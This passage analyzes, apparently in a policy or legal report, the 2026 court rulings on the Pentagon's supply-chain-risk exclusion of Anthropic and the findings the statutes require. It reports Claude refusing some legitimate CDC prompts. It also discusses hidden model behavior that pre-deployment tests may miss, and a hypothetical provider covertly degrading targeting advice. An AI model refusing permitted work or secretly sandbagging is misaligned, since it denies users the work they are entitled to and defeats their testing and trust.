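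Michael later explained the "approval role" in a court declaration. He wrote that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations. Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, since the alternative was a prohibition with no exceptions. But no commander would want to phone a supplier for permission during an attack, which is a good reason to buy a different model but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would tamper with the one it had supplied.

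The complaint about military operations concerned a single episode, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the D.C. Circuit opinion by the AI news site Bot Mutiny, cites media reports in the record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software company, about Claude's role in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

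The two courts gave this episode very different weight. The California court noted that nobody had identified any step Anthropic took to stop the operation, and that there was no evidence of whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the task or the morality or legality of the operation. Before the exclusion, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the government did not dispute this. The D.C. Circuit majority described a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use, which left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

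### What Anthropic can change, and when

Michael's most serious technical claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, did not hold up in the California case. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, stated in a declaration that the company has no such control over a deployed model, and the government offered no evidence against this. By August, according to the court, the government had backed away from the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The Pentagon had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it did not claim to have found any.

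The warning about drift was also wrong for models already in use. A deployed Claude model is static, so it does not degrade by itself and Anthropic cannot feed it new data. A new version may behave differently, but before it is deployed, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test it on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests but does not run or supervise these tests. The Pentagon decides when to deploy the new version.

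Tests like these would probably catch a model that regularly refused to analyze military targets. They would be less reliable at catching behavior that a developer had hidden and that appeared only in rare conditions. The California court acknowledged that many defense technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. The court saw this as a reason not to single out Anthropic, because the Pentagon accepts the same risk from its other suppliers.

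Anthropic has far more influence over a model it has not yet delivered. The D.C. Circuit opinion describes how the company uses training to limit what Claude will do. Anthropic has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution" it wrote for the model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said this makes Claude follow general principles such as "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" and respecting privacy and political freedom. According to Amodei, the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

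The Pentagon's most persuasive technical point is that a model that applies general principles can refuse a request nobody at the company considered in advance, so neither side can list every possible refusal before an operation begins. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

The government's lawyers in California repeatedly cited one example from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The California court found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The incident is evidence that Claude can refuse legitimate government work and that Anthropic will help when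 that happens.

Unpredictability alone does not fit either definition well. Bloomberg reported that at oral argument in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were enough to justify the exclusion. But a model that makes a mistake nobody intended is unreliable, and an agency can refuse to buy it for that reason without finding that anyone might sabotage or manipulate it. To call it a supply chain risk, the agency has to point to something a person did or may do, such as a choice the developer makes in training.

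### Section 3252 and covert acts

Section 3252 covers only the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system. The California court read this language as "directed at covert acts or hacks", not at positions a supplier takes openly in contract talks. It found support in the 2010 Senate report, which warned of "counterfeit or malicious code and other defects" from suppliers.

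The court also drew an inference from the procedure in Section 3252, which does not give a supplier the advance hearing that a contractor facing debarment normally gets. It presumed that Congress left out the hearing because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. On that view, Congress was not thinking of an American contractor that disagreed with the Pentagon about terms.

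Anthropic had openly stated its two prohibitions and defended them for months, so the Pentagon needed some reason to think that the company would go further and secretly tamper with its model. The government's lawyers argued that a company which had made hostile public statements and questioned a military operation might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. The court found nothing to support that inference. It thought sabotage would be a surprising end to months of "cordial" negotiations. The government also no longer relied on any technical capability unique to Anthropic.

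Finally, the court reasoned that under the government's reading, an agency's distrust would be enough to justify a designation. The secretary could then designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the requirement that an exclusion be "necessary" to reduce supply chain risk would mean little. The court concluded that Anthropic did not meet the definition even with maximum deference to the Pentagon.

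The California court looked for an "articulable basis" to suspect covert sabotage, which the Pentagon might have met with a suspicious piece of code or an employee's threat. The court did not require proof of intent. Such a requirement would make Section 3252, which covers what an adversary "may" do, useless against an enemy careful enough to hide its plans.

### Section 4713 and what a supplier does

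Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, reached the opposite result under the 2018 definition. Their argument had five steps:

1. The risk can come from "any person", so the supplier does not have to be an adversary.
2. To "manipulate" means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow", in the definitions that CCIA quotes from the opinion. Neither word requires a bad motive or secrecy, and the verbs around them do not add that requirement.
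3. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. It therefore manipulates the model's design so as to deny a function to the user.
4. The Pentagon cannot avoid this by keeping a version it has already tested, because it needs new versions and Anthropic shapes each of them.
5. Given Claude's past refusals and the dispute over the overseas operation, the Pentagon had ample support for finding a risk.

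In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said that it had no backdoor or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

That answer explains how the majority could uphold the exclusion even if Anthropic had no control over deployed models. Anthropic's evidence was about the models the Pentagon already had, but the majority was concerned with those the Pentagon would need next. AI improves so quickly that a military that never replaced its model would soon be at a disadvantage. The Pentagon could test a new version and refuse to install it, but it would then have to keep the old one or find another vendor.

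The third step is the weakest. The two prohibitions that caused the dispute existed only in the contract. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit had itself described Anthropic's refusal to authorize those uses by contract as "the impetus for the determination". The model limits that the opinion describes, such as the one on biological weapons, were not in dispute. To connect the contract prohibitions to the model, the Pentagon had to predict that Anthropic might train its contract terms into a later model.

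The prediction is plausible. Anthropic told the California court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and a company that feels so strongly might well want its model to respect them. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned at oral argument of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But Anthropic had so far only given up restrictions, so the Pentagon had little reason, based on that record, to expect new ones.

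The two courts do not directly contradict each other about the law. The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252, but that those conclusions did not control a case under the broader 2018 law, Section 4713. A supplier can therefore be a supply chain risk under Section 4713 without being one under Section 3252. This gives the Pentagon a reason to use Section 4713, which also covers more of the department's purchases, whenever it can.

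Some supporters of the government think the California court's August decision was wrong even under Section 3252. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the ruling gave too little weight to "operational uncertainty" when the vendor of a mission-critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Joel Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. He agreed that courts should review national security claims and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

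Thayer has a point about military risk. If targeting software stops working during a mission, the soldiers who depend on it face the same danger whether a spy or a principled engineer is responsible. The Pentagon needs a way to avoid that danger, but it can often just buy from another supplier. The government argued in California that ordinary buying decisions would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This is the best practical argument for using an exclusion statute, but Michael's memorandum did not mention it, and the California court thought ordinary procurement rules could address the subcontractor problem.

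Soon after Hegseth's announcement, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, acknowledged that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" but concluded that the designation went beyond what the statute authorized. The D.C. Circuit majority has since rejected that conclusion for Section 4713, but the case still centers on the distinction between an unreliable vendor and a dangerous one.

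### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. Courts often apply a similar rule to lists, under which a general phrase that follows specific examples usually covers only things of the same sort. For example, a restaurant's ban on "dogs, cats and other animals" would not cover diners, although humans are animals.

Section 4713 lists "otherwise manipulate" after "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" and "extract data". In a passage of her dissent quoted by CCIA, Henderson concluded that the definition covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found that the legislative history also pointed to "nefarious actors". Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly which uses it would not allow, so in her view the law did not cover the company's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

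Henderson also objected that the majority's reading makes the word "risk" almost meaningless. Under that reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would present "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic could face the same threat. Because she would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute, she did not reach its free-speech claim, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) noted.

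The statute's wording also supports her position. Its definition uses "manipulate" twice, covering a person who may manipulate a product's design so as to manipulate its function. If the word means only skilled control, the definition describes software engineering. The word "sabotage" would also add very little, since anyone who sabotages a product is controlling it in some way.

Other parts of the text favor the majority. When Congress wrote the new definition, it replaced both "adversary" and "subvert" from the 2010 definition with broader words, and courts usually presume that a change in wording reflects a change in meaning. Congress also put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, so the text does not clearly require malice for the others. Extracting data does not always involve deceit either, since a company may collect data from its customers under published terms.

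Another possible reason for the change to "any person" is that the person who interferes with a product may not be its supplier. In the Kaspersky dispute that preceded the 2018 act, officials worried that the Russian government could exploit the company's antivirus software with or without its help. The phrase "any person" removes the need to decide whether a criminal or a disloyal employee counts as an adversary, but it does not specify what that person has to do.

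The majority's holding that Section 4713 does not require an adversary is therefore well supported. Its reading of "manipulate" is much less convincing, because it would cover almost any design choice that limits what a customer can do. Under that reading, a drone maker that blocks flights near airports and a software company that locks unlicensed features would both be manipulating their products so as to deny a function. The agency would still have to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable, but nearly all technology companies would meet the definition.

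The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* supports Anthropic on different grounds, arguing that Section 4713 defines risk "in technical, operational terms" and that the wider act puts mitigation ahead of outright bans. This reading would shift attention from how far officials trust a supplier to what the supplier can do to a product. It helps Anthropic with models already in use, which the company cannot change, but less with future models, which it can.

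### Legislative history and the request for rehearing

If the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the case, it can choose between these readings. Anthropic has argued since its first filings in March that Congress wrote the definition to guard against "[h]ostile nation states and other bad actors". It described itself as an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. If the full court accepted that argument, or Henderson's version of it, the designation would fail without a ruling on free speech.

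Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (by the full court), criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argued that the legislative history (the hearings, committee reports and floor statements that judges sometimes use to interpret a law) points to different threats.

Courts rely on this material less than they once did. Frazier acknowledged that it cannot decide a case by itself, and quoted Justice Elena Kagan's remark that "We're all textualists now", meaning that judges of every outlook start with the statute's words. But he also noted that justices with different approaches have recently been willing to look beyond the text.

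The Senate report that helped Anthropic in California was written in 2010 about what became Section 3252, so it is only indirect evidence of what Congress meant in the 2018 act. The 2018 act's own legislative history is more relevant but also limited as evidence. Congress often responds to one threat with a law that covers others, and "any person" would be an odd phrase to choose for a law aimed only at hostile states.

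Legislative history is more useful when a word has two ordinary meanings. "Manipulate" can describe a surgeon handling an instrument or a fraudster deceiving a victim, and a dictionary can't settle which meaning Congress intended. Evidence that Congress was concerned with spies, tampering and hidden code would be a good reason to choose the meaning that involves deception. It would not justify requiring that the supplier be foreign, because the text contains no such requirement.

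### Four hypothetical suppliers

The judges did not decide any of the following cases, so the answers are inferences from their reasoning. The answers cover only the definition of a supply chain risk, not the other findings an agency has to make.

| Supplier | Section 3252 (California court) | Section 4713 (majority) | Section 4713 (dissent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a backdoor in its software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
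| Publishes a policy on what its model will refuse | No | Yes | No |
| May cancel its service under the contract | No | Unclear | No |
| Can cut off cloud access at once | Only if there is reason to suspect covert sabotage | Probably, if there is reason to expect a cutoff | Only if there is reason to suspect subversion by deceit |

#### A secret backdoor

A company that hides a backdoor in its software to spy on the Pentagon meets the test under all three readings. A harder case is a hidden login that engineers added only to repair crashes, but that a foreign intelligence service could find and use. The product would still present a risk under all three readings, because the foreign service would be an adversary acting in secret and the supplier itself does not have to be the wrongdoer.

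#### A published refusal policy

Suppose a model provider announces that its model will not select human targets, and trains the model to refuse. Under the majority's reading, the provider has manipulated the model's design so as to deny a function. Under the other two readings it has not, because it has hidden nothing and the Pentagon can choose a different model before any operation depends on this one. The government's case against Anthropic was weaker than its case against this hypothetical provider would be, because Anthropic's two prohibitions were only in the contract.

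A provider that promised full cooperation but secretly trained its model to give slightly worse advice about targets would be committing sabotage on any reading. This would be more dangerous than an open refusal because the user might not notice.

A vague policy is a harder case. If a provider says only that its model will decline "harmful" requests, the Pentagon cannot tell which orders the model will follow. The military's concern is legitimate, but the dissent's test would still protect the provider because it has not deceived anyone. The Pentagon could ask for a more precise policy or test the model on the tasks it cares about.

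#### A vendor that may cancel

Many vendors can end a contract after giving notice. If the vendor's program runs on the Pentagon's own computers, cancellation may end updates and support, but it does not alter the program. An open decision to stop selling is neither covert sabotage nor deceit, so neither of the narrower readings applies.

Under the majority's reading, the government could argue that the vendor would "deny" the Pentagon a product by controlling its distribution or maintenance, two stages that Section 4713 lists. But if a cancellation clause were enough to make a company a supply chain risk, a large share of the Pentagon's commercial suppliers would qualify. The majority relied on restrictions inside Claude and on a history of refusals, so a court could uphold its reasoning without holding that a cancellation clause is enough.

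#### A cloud company that can cut off access

A cloud company that runs a model on its own machines can stop the Pentagon's access to it, possibly within minutes. Michael wrongly attributed this power to Anthropic. One decision by the cloud company could also affect every model it hosts. If risk is judged by what a supplier can do, a cloud company can be a greater risk than a model provider.

The ability to cut off service cannot be enough on its own, however, or the Pentagon could exclude every company that sells it cloud services. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon would probably need some reason to expect a cutoff, such as an earlier threat or a dispute over how the military was using the service. Under the narrower readings, it would need reason to suspect something like a deliberate shutdown disguised as a technical fault.

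An open threat is the hardest case for Judge Henderson's approach. Suppose the company announces that it will switch off a military system during an operation unless the Pentagon changes its policy. Her test might not cover this because the company has deceived no one. The government could answer that deliberately disabling a system in use is sabotage even if the company gives a warning. A rated order might keep the service running for the moment, but the Pentagon would have an obvious reason to exclude the company afterward.

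This example suggests that deceit is too narrow a test, just as control is too broad. A court could instead ask whether the supplier might interfere with a product in a way the customer had not agreed to. That test would cover the backdoor, the secretly weakened model and the sudden cutoff, but not a disclosed refusal policy or a cancellation that follows the contract. It would protect Anthropic as long as the company told the Pentagon about any new restrictions before the Pentagon installed a new model.

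## The records and notices an agency must produce

Even if a company meets the definition of a supply chain risk, an agency can exclude it only after making certain written findings and notifying certain people, mostly in a fixed order. The Defense Production Act requires much less paperwork before the government compels a supplier, and it leaves more of the record-keeping to the supplier.

These documents can determine the outcome of a lawsuit because a court normally judges a decision on the administrative record, the documents before the agency when it decided. Officials who leave a good reason out of the file may be unable to rely on it later. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon's record on Anthropic "slim" and found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale.

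### Section 3252

The secretary must complete these steps before he excludes a company:

1. Consult procurement or other relevant officials.
2. Obtain a risk assessment from the under secretary of defense for intelligence.
3. Obtain a joint recommendation, based on that assessment, from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the chief information officer.
4. Find in writing that national security requires the exclusion as a way to reduce supply chain risk.
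5. Find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
6. Notify the appropriate congressional committees, explain the basis for the decision, and discuss which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they were not reasonably available.

Steps 2 and 3 come from the Pentagon's regulation, 48 C.F.R. § 239.7304, and the others come from the statute. Congress simplified the statute in December 2024, but an agency has to follow its regulations until it amends them.

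The list does not include advance notice to the supplier. The California court saw the internal steps and the report to Congress as a substitute for the hearing that a contractor facing debarment normally gets. Writing down the alternatives preserves the secretary's analysis and lets Congress check it. If he leaves that discussion out, nobody outside the Pentagon can check his reasoning before the exclusion takes effect. (The Constitution may separately entitle an American company to notice.)

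The secretary may classify both the determination and the notice to Congress. He may also withhold his reasons from the supplier, but the regulation requires him to find in writing that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them. He still has to give his reasons to Congress.

### Section 4713

Under Section 4713, an agency normally has to hear from the supplier before it decides:

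1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action, after reviewing any available risk assessment.
2. The agency notifies the supplier of the recommendation and the information behind it, and gives the supplier 30 days to respond.
3. The agency head considers the response and consults the agency's chief information security officer.
4. The agency head finds in writing that the action is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and specifies which purchases the decision covers.
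5. The agency notifies Congress, including the joint recommendation and a discussion of the alternatives.
6. The agency head reviews the determination every year and changes the exclusion if appropriate.

An agency head can postpone the notice to the supplier after determining that "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority". As the D.C. Circuit explained, he must give the supplier notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the emergency. He can also delay the notice to Congress. But even in an emergency, he must make the written findings, including the one on less intrusive measures, before he acts.

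The agency may classify the recommendation, the determination and the notice to Congress. It must give the supplier the information behind the recommendation, but only as far as national security and law enforcement interests allow. If the supplier sues, the government files the administrative record with the D.C. Circuit, and the judges can read classified parts that the supplier never sees.

### The Defense Production Act

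The paperwork for a rated order is simpler, and the supplier produces part of it:

1. The responsible cabinet secretary determines in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Control of a material's general civilian distribution also requires the stricter § 4511(b) findings and the president's approval.
2. The buyer issues an order with a rating, a delivery date, a signature and the required certification.
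3. The supplier accepts or rejects the order in writing and gives reasons for any rejection. If it later expects a delay, it notifies the buyer.
4. The supplier keeps accurate and complete records of the transaction for at least three years and shows them to the Commerce Department on request.

An allocation order has to describe the required action in detail and give its start and end dates. Commerce must sign it, state that compliance is mandatory and attach a copy of the regulation.

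The government does not have to tell a supplier why it rated an order, discuss milder alternatives or notify Congress of each order. But the supplier needs good records to defend itself. The hypothetical cloud company that had to find 6,000 accelerators for the Pentagon, for example, should keep the order, the date it arrived, the company's reservation schedule at the time and a list of the customers it displaced. If one of those customers sues, the company will need these records to show that the rated order caused its breach.

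A rated order can be part of a classified contract, but the supplier must still know the rating and the delivery date to comply. The Act protects business information that the government collects through industry surveys. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish the information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense.

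Anthropic never received a rated order, so the 2026 record concerns only the two exclusion statutes.

### The 2026 file on Anthropic

| Date | Document or event | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth threatens to designate Anthropic | No risk assessment in the file |
| February 26 | A vendor's preliminary due diligence report | No evidence of the risks the Pentagon later cited |
| February 27 | Trump's and Hegseth's posts | They announce the outcome before any formal finding |
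| March 2 | Michael's risk memorandum | Not from the under secretary for intelligence |
| March 3 | Joint recommendation, determinations and letters to Congress | No discussion of less intrusive measures in the Section 3252 papers |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives the two notice letters | The underlying determinations are not included |
| March 17 and 24 | Michael's declarations in court | Written after the decision, with different emphases |
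| March 19 | Supplemental notice with supporting materials | Sixteen days after the determination |
| June 3 | Hegseth refuses to reconsider | Three months after the exclusion began |

#### The timing

In a post on Friday, February 27, Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic, ending with "This decision is final." Michael's memorandum is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. The file contains no record of an earlier supply chain concern about Anthropic.

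An official is allowed to have a preference before the formal process starts. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Biden administration's second attempt to end an immigration program, even though officials had already wanted to end it. The California court accepted the principle but noted that the officials in *Biden* had spent six weeks on their new decision. The Pentagon wrote its factual basis in one business day and finished in two. The court inferred that officials had produced the file to justify a result Hegseth had already ordered.

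#### The risk assessment

The right two officials made the joint recommendation, but they did not base it on an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, they cited a risk analysis from the chief information officer and attached the memorandum by Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Michael told the court that, after several reorganizations in 2025, his office had taken over supply chain risk assessments for AI because of its expertise. His office may well have known more about AI models than the intelligence office did. But the Pentagon had not amended the regulation, and Michael did not say that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable.

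The lack of an assessment by the intelligence office mattered because Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic and had spent three months in the dispute. Someone in that office who had not been involved might have asked whether the company was dangerous or merely difficult to bargain with.

#### The letters to Congress

Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees when he made the Section 3252 designation. The letters repeated the conclusion that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither they nor the determination identified any measure the department had considered. Michael later declared that the department had considered "less restrictive means" but did not name any.

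Secrecy does not explain these omissions, because the Pentagon could have sent Congress a classified discussion, and it filed the whole Section 3252 record on the California court's public docket.

#### The notices to Anthropic

The letters Anthropic received on March 4 gave it the Pentagon's conclusions, and the Section 3252 letter allowed 30 days for an appeal, but the company did not have the documents it needed to respond. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), it did not receive the Section 4713 determination until March 19, ten days after it sued. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that on the same day the government filed its opposition to Anthropic's request to suspend the exclusion.

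The supplemental notice of March 19 began the exchange that Section 4713 normally requires before a decision. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3, about two weeks after oral argument. Supplemental briefs were due the next day. Anthropic filed its brief shortly after noon and wrote to the court about the refusal that evening. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that Anthropic complained that the government should have notified it sooner.

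The Pentagon invoked the urgency exception to justify the late notice. Its best argument was that American forces were fighting and could not depend on a supplier the department distrusted. But the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. It could have notified Anthropic on February 27, received a response by March 29 and still had five months left. The urgency argument is stronger for new purchases, because the Pentagon might not have wanted to build Claude into more systems while it waited for a response. That concern would support a short pause on new contracts, but not clearly a full exclusion before Anthropic could reply.

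### Less intrusive measures

Neither statute lists the less intrusive measures an agency must consider. The requirement that they be "reasonably available" lets an agency reject a measure because it would be too slow, expensive or unreliable, but officials must first identify the measure and compare it with the risk.

The Pentagon had several options to consider for Claude:

| Measure | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
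|---|---|---|
| Keep the version already tested | Prevents Anthropic from changing the model in use | The military eventually needs a better model |
| Test new versions more thoroughly | Finds many refusals before deployment | May miss behavior a developer has hidden |
| Move to another vendor under ordinary procurement rules | Ends the Pentagon's own reliance on Claude | Contractors might still use it |
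| Restrict Claude on particular programs | Protects the most sensitive work | Officials must review many uses |
| Exclude Anthropic only from weapons and intelligence systems | Leaves low-risk office uses alone | Some systems are hard to classify |

The California court gave the most weight to ordinary procurement rules, which it thought could also deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. The record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon considered those rules inadequate.

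Hegseth's written statement that no milder measure was available did not satisfy the court, because nothing showed that anyone had looked for one. The court relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling that an agency acts unlawfully when it gives "mere lip service" to a legal standard. It treated the Pentagon's omission both as a breach of Section 3252's procedure and as a sign that officials had ignored an important part of the problem.

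The D.C. Circuit majority was much more accepting. Judge Katsas wrote that Hegseth chose "a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of a "granular inquiry" into every possible use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's prime contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026).

This is a sensible objection to reviewing contracts one by one, because thousands of companies supply the Pentagon and many could use Claude in ways their contracts do not mention. But it does not rule out every alternative. The Pentagon could have excluded Claude from a few categories of systems, or refused new versions until they passed stricter tests, without examining every contractor. Anthropic had argued that the Pentagon should have considered "narrower procurement actions and operational controls".

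The six-month phase-out also weakens the case for ending all use of Claude. The Pentagon was willing to keep using Claude while it found a replacement, so some form of controlled use must have been available for a time. Controlled use might not have stayed safe indefinitely, especially once the Pentagon needed a new version, but the Pentagon should have explained why controls that were good enough for six months could not work for longer.

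The California court's approach fits the statutory text better. Both statutes require the notice to Congress to discuss the alternatives, and that requirement would achieve little if an agency could satisfy it by saying that a broad exclusion was easier. The D.C. Circuit majority had a reasonable point about cost, but Congress required the agency to explain it.

### Why one court found the errors harmful

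Federal law requires courts to take account of prejudicial error, so before overturning a decision for a procedural mistake, they ask whether the mistake might have affected the outcome. They usually treat a wrong date on a letter as harmless, but not an agency's failure to consider a factor Congress required it to consider.

In the California case, the government argued that its mistakes had made no difference, citing Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action" and Congress's failure to ask for more information. The court applied a Ninth Circuit test under which an error is harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the result. It reasoned that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had received better information, and it could not tell what Congress would have done with a proper explanation.

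The memorandum's technical mistakes support that conclusion. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and he repeated the warning in his March 17 declaration. In his March 24 declaration, he dropped it and discussed only the risk from model updates. An assessment by the intelligence office, or a response from Anthropic, could have exposed the mistake before Hegseth signed anything. Better information led the government to change its reasons, but Hegseth still upheld the Section 4713 exclusion in June, when the Pentagon already knew that Anthropic disputed the claim.

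The D.C. Circuit considered a different problem, the lack of advance notice under Section 4713. It held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since received the supporting materials, responded and lost. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority wrote that the company had "already mounted a failed challenge" and could no longer show that not being heard earlier had harmed it. The majority therefore did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had met the statute's urgency exception.

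Much of the difference between the rulings comes from what the Pentagon did afterward. It eventually gave Anthropic the notice that Section 4713 requires, and even a late notice can give the supplier a chance to respond. But the California court found no sign that the Pentagon ever obtained the intelligence assessment or sent the committees the discussion of alternatives.

The courts also framed the question differently. In California, any real doubt about the effect of the errors helped Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority looked for proof that Anthropic was still worse off after the June decision, which is much harder to show.

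Anthropic had anticipated the majority's argument. In July, MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* reported Anthropic's position that the June decision did not cure the defects in the original designation. Anthropic's April brief had cited *New Jersey v. EPA* (1980), in which the D.C. Circuit refused to accept comments collected after a rule took effect as a substitute for those the agency should have sought beforehand. People find it hard to reverse a decision they have already defended in public. If an agency can skip notice and then cure the error by rejecting a late response, it has little reason to give notice on time.

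The government can reasonably answer that the 1980 case concerned a general rule, while Congress wrote a late-notice procedure into Section 4713 and so accepted that some suppliers would have to respond after an exclusion had begun. But Congress limited that procedure to urgent cases, so the majority should have decided whether this case was urgent before relying on the later exchange. The Pentagon followed the statute if the case was urgent and March 19 was soon enough. If the case was not urgent, the ruling lets the Pentagon use the late-notice procedure where Congress did not allow it.

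*Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit's August 2026 decision about the Chinese sensor maker, supports the opposite conclusion. The court said it "cannot presume" that a chance to respond before the agency's decision became final would have had no effect. The California court relied on that passage nine days later. The Pentagon can distinguish *Hesai* because Anthropic did get a full chance to respond, although late. Still, the two D.C. Circuit decisions conflict somewhat on how much an early chance to respond matters.

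Even a harmful procedural error does not always end an exclusion. In *Hesai* and in two older cases about groups designated as terrorist organizations, the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors but left the designations in place while the agencies corrected them. The California court refused to leave Anthropic's designation in place because it had also found that the company did not meet the definition in Section 3252. If the only errors had been procedural, the Pentagon might have kept the designation while it completed the file.

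### Reasons written after a decision

The basic rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it. The rule keeps the decision with the officials responsible for it. Without it, the agency's lawyers could search for a better justification after someone sued, and nobody would know whether the officials would have acted for that reason.

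An agency can still explain its original reasoning more fully. For example, if a memorandum states that a model "failed security testing", an official may later describe the tests he had seen before the decision, but he cannot add a test run a month after it.

An agency that wants to rely on new reasons has to make a new decision. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the department had ended a program that protected some immigrants from deportation, and a judge found its explanation inadequate. A new secretary then wrote a memorandum with further reasons but did not issue a new decision. The Supreme Court refused to consider reasons missing from the original decision. It could have reviewed them if the secretary had made a new decision and followed the required procedure.

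The Pentagon added Michael's two declarations to the record in California as a fuller explanation of its original reasoning. They clarified what he had meant by Anthropic's "approval role", but they and the later briefs also changed the main alleged threat from interference during an operation to a secretly altered update. The government eventually told the court that real-time access to deployed models was not the department's "true concern". The California court treated these changes as evidence that the stated reasons were not the real ones.

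The government also cited a message Amodei sent to his staff on February 27, which criticized the Pentagon and called the safety arrangements in a rival's military contract "safety theater". A news site published the message on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination. Nothing in the record suggested that Pentagon officials had seen it before then, so it could not have been one of their reasons.

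Anthropic also introduced late evidence, a declaration about how Claude works. The California court considered it because the administrative record did not explain the technology. The court used the declaration as background, not to judge whether Hegseth's choice was wise. The government had also relied on the declaration to describe how the Pentagon tests models.

Courts can also look outside the record if there is strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match what officials had done. The California court relied on that case when it considered Michael's email of March 4, in which he described a contract with Anthropic as "very close" two days after calling the company hostile in his memorandum. The court said it would have reached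 the same conclusion without the email.

Hegseth's June 3 refusal has a stronger legal basis than the declarations. Under Section 4713, an agency that has used the urgency exception must consider the supplier's response and change its determination if appropriate. The refusal was therefore an official decision by the person authorized to make it, and Anthropic filed a separate petition against it. In a filing quoted by MLex, the government argued that the D.C. Circuit should rule on the merits because Hegseth "has now acted on the reconsideration request". A court reviewing the June decision can consider the reasons Hegseth gave in June, but those reasons cannot show what he had considered in March.

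### An adequate file on a model provider

If the Pentagon fears that a model provider will train new restrictions into its next model, an official who is not negotiating with the company should assess that risk before anyone announces a decision. For a Section 3252 exclusion, the under secretary for intelligence must provide the assessment unless the Pentagon changes its regulation.

The assessment should identify who can change the model at each stage and what the Pentagon's tests can detect. It should also list past refusals, with the model version, the task, the effect on the user and the provider's response. If a model refused 40 of 2,000 test requests and the provider reduced that to three, officials need both figures. Recording only that users have "lost trust" in the provider would not help a court distinguish a security risk from a contract dispute.

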